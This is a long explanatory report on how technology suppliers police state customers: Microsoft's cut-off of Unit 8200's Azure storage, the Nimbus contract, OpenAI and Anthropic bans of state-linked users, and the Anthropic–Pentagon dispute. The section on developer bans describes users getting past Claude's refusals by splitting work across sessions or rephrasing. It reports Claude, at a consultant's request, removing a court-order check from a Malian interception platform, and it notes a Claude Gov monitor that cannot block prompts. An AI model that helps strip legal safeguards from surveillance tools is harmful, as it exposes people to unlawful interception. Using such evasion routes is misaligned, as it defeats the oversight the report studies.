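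The other evidence came from the journalists' sources. Smith thanked the *Guardian* and said its reporting had relied partly on people outside Microsoft, who had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. The intelligence officers fit that description. But the *Guardian* also had internal Microsoft documents, so some of the evidence had been in the company's own files during the first review.

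The Decoder criticised Microsoft for never examining the contents of the military data. Doing so would probably have established what the files were, but it would also have shown every other customer that Microsoft might open their files after a critical press report. Lawyers and consultants would also have had to listen to the private calls of the people whose privacy Microsoft was supposedly protecting. The ministry could have agreed to let someone it trusted check a sample, though there is no sign that either side proposed this.

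### "Evidence that supports elements" of a report

Smith said that Microsoft had "found evidence that supports elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft's terms do not forbid either, and the stored data could have been routine material such as payroll records. The evidence Microsoft has described publicly therefore does not show a breach of those terms.

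Microsoft apparently went further in private. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, reported that the company had told Israeli officials Unit 8200 had violated its terms of service by storing the surveillance data in Azure. Either Microsoft had stronger evidence than it published, or it concluded that the journalists were probably right about the calls because its records matched their account of the storage.

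If it was the second, the threshold for evidence was roughly a detailed and credible allegation that the company could partly confirm. By the US State Department's 2020 guidance, this was more than enough for suspension but perhaps not for termination.

A threshold like this is risky for customers because the parts of an allegation that a supplier can confirm may be innocent, while nobody has checked the part that would be a breach. A false story about a real storage account would also have "elements" that the supplier's records supported. The risk was smaller here because the reporters had several sources inside Israeli intelligence and the ministry had a chance to answer.

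### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services, for one unit of the ministry. Smith did not name the unit, but the press identified it as Unit 8200. Microsoft acted 50 days after the investigation was published, before Covington had finished its work.

Other parts of the military could still use Azure. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* listed the ministry as a continuing customer for software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including language translation. Microsoft also continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

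Microsoft calls the decision a "suspension" in its summary, though many news reports called it a termination. The company says it discussed the decision with the ministry and gave its representatives a chance to show that they had used the disabled services in line with the terms. It does not say whether the ministry offered any information. Microsoft has not announced restoring any of the services, so the suspension may have become permanent without a second decision.

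This put the burden of proof on the customer, which is reasonable in principle because the ministry, unlike Microsoft, knew what was in its files. But an intelligence service may be unable to defend itself without revealing secrets, as Italy's agencies argued when Paragon asked to check their logs. Microsoft avoided that dispute because it ran the servers, which let it reach a decision and switch off the services without the ministry's cooperation.

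Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups considered the suspension too narrow. In October they published a letter asking Microsoft to suspend any business that was contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military or other government bodies. Amnesty International noted that Microsoft was still supplying the ministry with products for security and military purposes. The narrow suspension fits Microsoft's evidence, which concerned one unit's storage, but it also leaves people outside the company unable to know whether other units were doing the same.

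### The journalists and the protesters

Employees had protested against the ministry's contracts for more than a year before Microsoft acted. Former employees founded the main group, No Azure for Apartheid, according to The National (2026). In May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference. That August, protesters got into Smith's office, and Microsoft fired two of the employees involved, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*.

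A group of 59 shareholders with more than $80 million in shares between them filed a proposal on 1 July 2025 asking Microsoft to report on how well its human rights checks worked. Their briefing, *Risky Business* (2025), questioned whether earlier outside reviews had been adequate.

The protests helped bring about the first review, which Microsoft said it had begun partly because of employees' concerns, but that review found nothing. The journalists then supplied details that the protesters had lacked and that Microsoft could look up: the name of a unit, the location of the data and the amount of storage. The protests probably still mattered in August and September, because they made the article harder for Microsoft to ignore. Smith announced the cut-off in a message to employees, which began by acknowledging that many of them cared about the subject.

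The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, gives credit more broadly, arguing in a post on Microsoft's conduct that public pressure, worker organising, journalism and advocacy together can force even the largest technology companies to respond. Their effects are difficult to separate in this case. Microsoft may also have had a legal motive. According to Globes, it was concerned that the ministry's use of servers in Europe exposed the company to legal and regulatory risk there. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a complaint about the stored calls with Ireland's data protection regulator, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, alleging that processing the data had "facilitated war crimes".

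### Where the data went

Unit 8200 may have moved the calls before Microsoft cut it off. JNS, a Jewish news agency, cites the *Guardian*'s report that the unit quickly took the data out of the Netherlands after the first article and reportedly moved it to AWS. Microsoft is more cautious in its 2026 summary, citing press reports that the ministry "apparently planned" to transfer the data to a competing cloud platform.

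The Israeli army did not comment on the record at the time. According to Berger, unnamed military officials told Israeli news outlets that the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data, and that there was "no damage" to the army's operational capabilities. Officials have reason to say this whether or not it is true.

If the *Guardian*'s report is right, the 50 days between the article and the cut-off let the unit keep its archive. Microsoft could have disabled the storage in August, while it investigated. That would have been a drastic step to take against a defence ministry at war based on a newspaper article, and the ministry might have lost material it was using to prevent attacks. But August was the only time Microsoft could have deprived the unit of the calls it had already collected. By late September, Microsoft could only be sure of stopping further use of its own services.

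Cloud storage is also easier to replace than most products that other suppliers have withdrawn. Several companies rent out storage on the scale Unit 8200 needed, whereas Ukraine has no ready substitute for Starlink. One source told the reporters that it would have been much cheaper for the unit to buy its own servers than to use Microsoft's. The custom-built area in Azure and the AI services may have been harder to reproduce than the storage.

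### The recordings in a US prosecution

A US criminal case suggests that the cut-off did more damage than the officials admitted. Prosecutors in Louisiana have charged Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza whom they accuse of taking part in the 7 October attacks. According to court documents cited by the US Department of Justice, he was an operative for the Democratic Front for the Liberation of Palestine, a militant group. The evidence includes six recordings of phone calls made on the day of the attacks.

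In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* reported that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had collected 50 recordings from two phone lines belonging to al-Muhtadi and given six to the FBI. In a document for the FBI, a Shin Bet representative wrote that Israel had been unable to access the original files since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to halt authentication, the process by which prosecutors show that the recordings are genuine. The Yeshiva World found no report of a ruling.

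The six copies still exist. According to the legal news site CAFE, American authorities obtained them in August 2025, before the cut-off. US courts generally accept a copy of a recording unless there is a genuine question about whether the original is authentic. The defence may try to raise such a question, which prosecutors would find harder to answer without the original files.

The Shin Bet's document appears to conflict with the claim that Unit 8200 had backed everything up. The backup may have been incomplete, or it may not have included files that the Shin Bet used. Israel may also have good backups but no access to the original files, and authentication may depend on the originals. Nobody has reported that Microsoft deleted them. If Microsoft still has them, an American court might be able to order it to produce them.

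The document comes from an Israeli agency, so it is also some of the most direct evidence that Israeli intelligence kept intercepted calls on Microsoft's servers. It contradicts the army's August 2025 statement that Microsoft had not worked with the military on storing data, unless the army meant something very narrow by "working with". It does not show mass surveillance, since recordings of one man's calls could have come from a targeted operation.

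Microsoft could have avoided some of this trouble by preserving the disabled files and letting the ministry request particular ones for court proceedings. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft offered this or Israel asked for it. The problem could also affect a Palestinian who wants to prove that the army unlawfully recorded his calls, since he would need the same archive.

### The departure of Microsoft's Israel manager

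In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, its general manager in Israel, would be "stepping down" after four years. The company praised the growth of the business under him and did not mention the inquiry.

Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that Haimovich was leaving because of it. Several weeks earlier, a Microsoft team had come to Israel to examine the sales department that worked with the defence ministry. It summoned Haimovich over a claim that the Israeli management had not been fully transparent about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left. Microsoft temporarily put its French subsidiary in charge of the Israeli one, and in August it hired Nati Amsterdam from the chipmaker Nvidia as the new general manager, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager*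 (2026).

According to Globes, the inquiry had by then gone beyond Unit 8200 and found that other units were also using Microsoft's products in ways the company considered breaches. Globes relied partly on an unnamed source in the software industry, and Microsoft declined to comment. If the report is right, it is unclear what Microsoft did about those units, since it has announced only one cut-off.

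No Azure for Apartheid accused Microsoft of trying to conceal its actions, according to The National. EFF made a similar point more mildly, writing that "we shouldn't have to infer the connection" between the manager's departure and the investigation. Microsoft may have legal reasons for not discussing why an employee left, but it could still have said whether anyone in Israel had known what the unit was storing. That would help explain why the first review failed.

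### The June 2026 follow-up

On 4 June 2026 Microsoft announced that the inquiry was over. Covington had finished its work some time after the cut-off, and its factual findings "remain the same". In the five-page summary, Microsoft lists five changes, some of which it had already begun.

1. It will strengthen the reviews it carries out before signing contracts for national security work.
2. It will look at how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments, and give them clearer guidance.
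3. It will periodically review its acceptable use and national security policies, and how they apply when a project changes or a conflict begins. It will also reconsider what should trigger extra human rights checks.
4. It will give employees more guidance on what its policies allow and when to report a concern.
5. It has added a section called "Trusted Technology Review" to its internal reporting site, where employees can anonymously report uses of its technology that they think break company policy.

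The second change addresses a serious problem. An employee with an Israeli clearance may know what a unit is doing, but Israeli law may forbid that employee to tell Microsoft's headquarters. Microsoft says it will continue to obey clearance laws everywhere, so better guidance cannot remove the conflict. The company could refuse projects that only cleared local staff are allowed to understand, or require the customer to tell someone at headquarters what the project is for, but it has not committed to either.

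The third change might also have helped. Unit 8200's archive began as a project about the West Bank, and the unit became more eager to store calls from Gaza after the war started. A scheduled review at that point would at least have required someone to ask why the ministry needed so much more storage.

None of the five changes would let Microsoft see what its customers store, so it will still depend on employees, journalists and other outsiders to tell it what the data is. The anonymous reporting channel may therefore be the most useful change, provided employees trust it. Some may not, after Microsoft fired people who took part in protests.

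The main criticism is that Microsoft has published so little. When it announced the second review, it promised to publish the factual findings. The summary gives them in one paragraph that adds almost nothing to Smith's message of September 2025. In it, Microsoft does not identify the unit, say which parts of the *Guardian*'s report the evidence supported, or mention the managers who left. Microsoft said attorneys directed the inquiry, which probably makes it easier to keep the full report confidential.

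On 7 December 2026, the evening before Microsoft's annual meeting, a coalition of legal and human rights groups sent the company a letter demanding the full findings. According to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), the groups also want an independent investigation of all Microsoft contracts with the Israeli government that may be contributing to serious violations of international law.

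The same day, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care or family visits. Citing records from a Microsoft whistleblower, they said servers in the Netherlands handled security and login functions for the app. Amnesty's Security Lab independently reviewed the records, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. The Israeli unit that runs the app said it complied with national privacy rules.

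A year after the cut-off, Microsoft again learned of possible misuse from a leak. It told Anadolu that it took the allegations seriously and would answer regulators' questions. It also said that, "for data protection reasons", it does not monitor what customers run on its cloud.

### The Nimbus contract

Google and Amazon may have much less freedom than Microsoft to cut off the Israeli military. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to Israel's government, including the army. Microsoft also sought the contract but lost, so its dealings with the ministry remained what it calls "a standard commercial relationship", governed by its usual terms.

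In October 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents about Nimbus. The documents reportedly forbid Google and Amazon from denying service to the Israeli government, even if it breaks their terms of service. A company that pulled out would face financial and legal penalties. An unnamed Israeli official said there were "no restrictions" on the kinds of information Israel could store.

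The documents also describe a secret signal, according to Android Authority's *Google calls allegations of 'secret code' in international cloud services deal 'absurd'* (2025). When a court or government orders a cloud company to hand over a customer's data, it often forbids the company to tell the customer. Under the reported arrangement, the company would instead signal the handover by paying Israel an amount based on the telephone code of the country that issued the order. An order from the United States (+1) would lead to a payment of 1,000 shekels, and one from Denmark (+45) to 4,500 shekels. If the company could not reveal even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels.

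Google called the allegations false. It told Android Authority that a request for proposals, which a government uses to invite bids, "does not reflect a final contract". It also said that Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy apply to Nimbus. An Amazon spokesperson said AWS had no process for getting around its duty to keep lawful orders confidential. In the statement Android Authority published, Amazon did not address whether it could suspend service to Israel.

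In +972 Magazine's account, which The Wire republished, the reporters say the leaked documents included a finalised version of the contract. That weakens Google's point about requests for proposals, which would be a good one if they had seen only an early draft. Google's other point does not contradict the reporting, because a contract can require a customer to follow the acceptable use policy and also forbid the supplier to suspend the customer for breaking it. Google did not address the important question of whether it may cut off Israel for a breach, and outsiders can't settle it because the contract is still secret.

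If the reporting is accurate, Israel had negotiated away AWS's usual suspension rights before any dispute arose. +972 Magazine reports that in 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned that human rights laws in France and Germany might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Amazon and Google also agreed to set up data centres in Israel, which would keep government data further from European regulators.

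EFF wants Google and Amazon to follow Microsoft's example. If the reported terms of the contract are real, the two companies could not suspend one unit's storage, as Microsoft did, without breaking the contract. They could still refuse new business or decline to build custom systems for the military.

Nimbus also affects what Microsoft's cut-off achieved. It is not known whether the archive of phone calls went to AWS, or whether Nimbus would cover it there. If both are true, Unit 8200 moved the archive from a supplier that could cut it off to one that had agreed not to. Security agencies may keep using private suppliers but demand contracts that rule out suspension, rather than avoid those suppliers as Berger warned they might.

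Israel's wider move away from Microsoft fits this pattern. Globes reported in May 2026 that defence computing units had recently moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as desktop software. But the government had been encouraging agencies to move since 2021, so Microsoft would have lost some of this business anyway. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue it on a smaller scale.

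## How AI developers detect and ban state-linked users, 2024–2026

Microsoft does not read what its cloud customers store, so it relied on journalists to learn what Unit 8200 was keeping there. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can read much of what people type into their services. Both have used this access to find and ban people who appeared to be working for governments, directly or through contractors. OpenAI has reported on its bans since February 2024. By October 2025, its reports had covered more than 40 networks, including networks of scammers and criminal hackers, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

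### How a developer finds misuse on its own service

ChatGPT and Claude run on remote servers, so their developers can keep copies of users' prompts and the models' replies. Developers can also run classifiers, automated systems that score text for signs of a forbidden use and then block the request or flag the account for a human investigator. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company also gets leads from its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources.

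A single prompt often proves little, because a spy and a student may both ask for a translation or a code fix. OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated requests. Some users try to hide these patterns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and split the work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the project's purpose. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spyware, but Anthropic's safeguards were less reliable when the user broke the work into smaller pieces.

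Investigators also look for links between accounts. Anthropic connected 16 accounts to two Iranian surveillance units. It found that two Chinese operations had used the same commercial VPN server, which hides a user's real location.

The best evidence is often what users write about themselves. Three Iranian propagandists signed up using VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then named their institutions and job titles in conversation with Claude. An AI developer may already have logs containing this kind of evidence, whereas a spyware maker such as NSO or Paragon has to ask its customer for them.

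Developers also find misuse through tips from outsiders. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. OpenAI's warning about a user who kept returning to its platform led Anthropic to a Kenyan political campaign, but Anthropic found no government involvement in it.

Anthropic tries to identify who is behind an account "where the evidence allows", but it can ban the account without knowing. It may not need to prove misuse by users in some countries. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, and OpenAI blocks access from Russia and North Korea, so anyone who uses a company's service from a country it blocks has already broken its rules.

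### Where the developer sees less

Some business customers arrange for the developer to delete their prompts and replies as soon as the model has answered. A classifier can still check each request, but an investigator cannot later piece together months of work. However, if a developer keeps prompts, governments can demand them. Anthropic publishes reports on the government data requests it receives.

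A developer also sees less when a cloud company resells its model. On Amazon's Bedrock, for example, Anthropic could tell from the usage information that an account was unusually busy, but not what the account was being used for.

A classified network is separate from the public internet and open only to people with a security clearance. If a model runs there, the developer's ordinary investigators can't see the prompts. Unless the contract lets some of the developer's cleared staff see them, the developer has to rely on the model's refusals and the customer's reports.

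A developer has the least control over a model whose weights (the numbers learned in training) are available to download. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model privately, so the developer sees none of the prompts and has no account to close.

### Proposals for Chinese surveillance tools

In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning several users who appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One asked ChatGPT for help with promotional material and project plans for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs were travelling.

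The evidence came mainly from the users' own descriptions of their work. OpenAI called the second user "likely connected to a government entity" but could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used either tool. A salesman might invent a government client or describe a system that was never built. OpenAI also thought these were individuals using ChatGPT on their own initiative rather than agencies adopting it.

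The bans probably achieved little. Neither user had asked ChatGPT to carry out the monitoring, and both could still write proposals without it. Two other banned users had asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but ChatGPT gave them only public information that did not answer their questions.

### A Chinese official's status reports

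OpenAI had much stronger evidence about a user it linked to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

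OpenAI's investigators found the hashtag named in the report on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, on accounts mostly created in late October. Other reports by the same user described a fake obituary and gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on a matching hoax in 2023. These matches make it unlikely that the user invented the operations, but they do not show which police body ran them.

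The user also described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local machines, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI banned one account, which presumably had little effect on an operation of that size. Social media companies seem to have done more damage to the Takaichi campaign. They removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, by the user's count.

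The account was still open two weeks after the refusal, which is the only reason OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead. OpenAI has not said whether it left the account open deliberately. A quick ban takes the tool away from the user, but it also stops the developer from seeing what the user does next. Work reports also exposed other users, including some whose accounts appear in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

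### Anthropic's surveillance cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a wider range of surveillance work, mostly by users the company linked to China or Iran. The company's confidence about who they worked for varies widely.

| Users | What they used Claude for | Link to a state, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters targeting Uyghurs in Syria | Profiling people from over 100 WhatsApp groups and writing to them in Syrian Arabic | Aligned with the Chinese government; low confidence that a contractor, not a state body, did the work |
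| A Chinese religious affairs desk | Files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong members | Believed to be linked to Chinese intelligence; one user claimed to be a state information security officer |
| Chinese local security bodies | Daily briefings on dissidents, and a list of ten citizens to "control" | Believed to be a city cyber police unit, a police academy student and a state security bureau |
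| A Chinese "public opinion" monitor | Scoring foreign news articles by political sensitivity | Medium confidence that a contractor was working for government clients |
| Two Iranian units | A malicious Firefox extension and an interface for a system of surveillance files | High confidence that they belonged to paramilitary domestic security bodies |
| S2T, a surveillance company | Sorting social media users by location and politics | A commercial supplier, probably with customers in the Gulf |

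Anthropic banned all of these users. It caught S2T at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the company had used the later stages of its system, which reportedly include phishing, on real targets. It was less successful with the Chinese local security bodies. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but the user rephrased the request and got the list of ten people. In another of these operations, Claude complied across many sessions without anyone intervening.

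In Mali, the ban came too late to stop a phone surveillance system. A consultant who was probably working with the state intelligence service used a Claude subscription to build Lakana 360, a platform for intercepting calls and messages on all three national mobile networks, which have about 25 million SIM cards between them. It can recognise a person's voice even if they change SIM card. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but at the consultant's request, Claude removed the court-order check from the part of the system that writes an intelligence file on any phone number.

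Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform, Lakana 360, runs on the service's own premises with local AI models. Anthropic acknowledged that the ban had disrupted the design work but "not the deployment of the platform". Websense's cut-off of Yemen had a similar weakness, although Yemen's filter became less useful without updates. Lakana 360 may also need repairs and new features, but another programmer or AI model could supply them.

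### The Russian and Iranian influence operations of 2026

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced two more sets of bans in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Russian operators had been running a front organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora. They controlled it through a fake persona, "Mia Clark", and its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

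OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted.

The operators wrote mostly in Russian, used VPNs and appeared to be in Russia. OpenAI did not formally attribute the campaign to anyone, but it saw signs of a connection to Politology, an organisation that reportedly took over influence work from the Wagner Group. Anthropic had also linked its Central African radio case to Politology, and wrote that Russia's foreign intelligence service was thought to have controlled the organisation since late 2023. If both companies are right, Politology was using both ChatGPT and Claude, and could have kept using one after being banned from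 the other.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, but also to forge supposedly leaked documents. The center's staff produced most of its published research themselves, so the center could have continued without ChatGPT. Exposure may have hurt the operation more than the ban did, because employees who had worked in good faith could learn who was behind it. OpenAI also shared its findings with the authorities.

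The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. X's records showed that one invented journalist, "Ervin B. Hoskins", connected through an app for West Asia, and Instagram's records placed his account in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Together with the Persian prompts, these records are good evidence that the operators were in Iran. They do not show that the operators worked for the government, and OpenAI named no sponsor. Hoskins's X and Instagram accounts appeared to have been suspended, but losing access to ChatGPT does not remove the published articles, and it is unclear how many outlets have taken them down.

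Earlier bans also had mixed results. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts from Russia that were promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The institute's website stayed up and kept posting, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. A Russian operation called "Stop News", which OpenAI had disrupted in 2024, returned to ChatGPT in 2025 and was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. By then it was making far fewer images, which the French agency VIGINUM connected with the operation's public exposure by OpenAI and Meta.

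Not all of the governments involved are American adversaries. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a user attacking the Muslim Brotherhood had links to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, compiled files on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan, and wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic says in one passage that such testimony was delivered in a live session, but in another that it cannot confirm that any of it reached its audience.

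Outsiders cannot check most of these findings, because only the developers have the prompts. The developers also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its examples are not typical. However, All Eyes on Wagner separately confirmed who was behind the Central African operation, and the S2T findings match a brochure that journalists had found in leaked Colombian military files.

### Why a ministry is harder to ban

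OpenAI and Anthropic risked little by banning these users. Each account brought in a subscription fee at most, and many of the users were not supposed to have access. A user who hid behind a VPN can't easily appeal, let alone sue, without admitting who they are. Most banned users try again with a new account.

A ministry with a negotiated contract buys in its own name and may have secured notice periods and special permissions. If the developer cuts it off, it can cancel other business or retaliate. It is also the customer most likely to want a classified network or a promise that the developer will keep no data. The developer may therefore have almost no evidence against a defence ministry, even if it has detailed evidence against an anonymous police officer who pays for a subscription.

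Mali falls between these two groups. According to Anthropic, the subscriber was one consultant, so the intelligence service benefited from Claude without needing a contract, and it kept its own system when the consultant lost his account.

### What the published policies forbid

According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, its usage policy prohibits non-consensual surveillance and any use that violates people's civil liberties or human rights. The ban covers building files on activists, journalists and dissidents. Anthropic also treats writing software for conventional weapons, including their aiming and control systems, as a violation. Since 2024, however, it has been willing to make exceptions for selected government agencies. Under the policy that took effect in September 2025, Anthropic could agree on different limits with a government customer, based on that customer's mission and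 legal powers, if it judged the safeguards adequate.

OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024. Its October 2025 policy still prohibited developing, buying or using weapons, and building facial recognition databases without people's consent. The policy allowed national security and intelligence work only if the company reviewed and approved it. This helps explain why OpenAI said the Chinese users had violated its policies on "national security uses". Another government could ask permission for similar work, though approval would not necessarily cover monitoring an ethnic minority.

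Google's policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI, revised in December 2024, banned tracking or monitoring people without their consent. It allowed exceptions where the public benefit outweighed the harm. The exception did not mention government customers but was broad enough to cover them. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms.

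None of these policies specifies how much evidence the company needs before it acts. In 2025, the companies' ordinary terms for individual users left this largely to the companies' judgement. Anthropic could close an account without notice if it believed the user had broken the rules. OpenAI had to "determine" that a user had breached its terms, but the terms did not specify how. All three companies let users appeal.

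A low threshold for banning anonymous accounts is reasonable. The group in Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude, and 30 days' notice would have given it time to copy more. A government customer could fairly expect notice and a chance to respond, but whether it gets them depends on its contract, which is usually secret.

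## Anthropic, its rivals and the Pentagon, 2025–2026

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on future use of Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep barring the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, while the Pentagon would accept no limits except the law. When Anthropic refused to give way, the government stopped buying from it and declared it a danger to national security. Anthropic did not accuse the Pentagon of misusing Claude or suspend its access.

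Governments in the earlier cases mostly denied the misuse, negotiated, or moved to another supplier. The US government had other suppliers ready, but it also punished Anthropic.

### A contract with two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

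The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model itself could identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch a strike.

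Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitor in Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. If a military unit had broken the rules, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a journalist or a whistleblower, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

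In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so by then the demand was general policy.

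Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Meanwhile, the argument became public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and the press quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

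Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous for the Pentagon to use and too important for it to lose.

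Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation in a post, adding that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred all military contractors from using Claude, even for routine office work such as writing invoices.

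The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation on 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

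Civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the health department, had already begun ending their use of Claude. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. The company estimated that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws at once. The laws have separate procedures for judicial review, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), so Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

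| | Defence procurement law | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March 2026: designation blocked for the time being | 8 April 2026: designation left in force |
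| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |

The courts differed from the start. In March the California judge, Rita Lin, wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command it "could just stop using Claude", Fortune (2026) reported. Two weeks later the D.C. Circuit refused to put the other designation on hold. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against having a court manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

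Anthropic could therefore win in California and still remain on the Pentagon's blacklist. A week after Lin's final ruling, Michael posted that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was right, because her ruling did not cover the designation under the 2018 law.

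### The California ruling

Lin ruled on three government actions together: Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the formal designation under the procurement law. She found that they were retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids.

Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not contest the second point but disputed the first, saying that bargaining over a contract is not speech. Lin answered that Amodei had been arguing in public about how far a government should go in using AI, which was a matter of public concern even though a contract was at stake.

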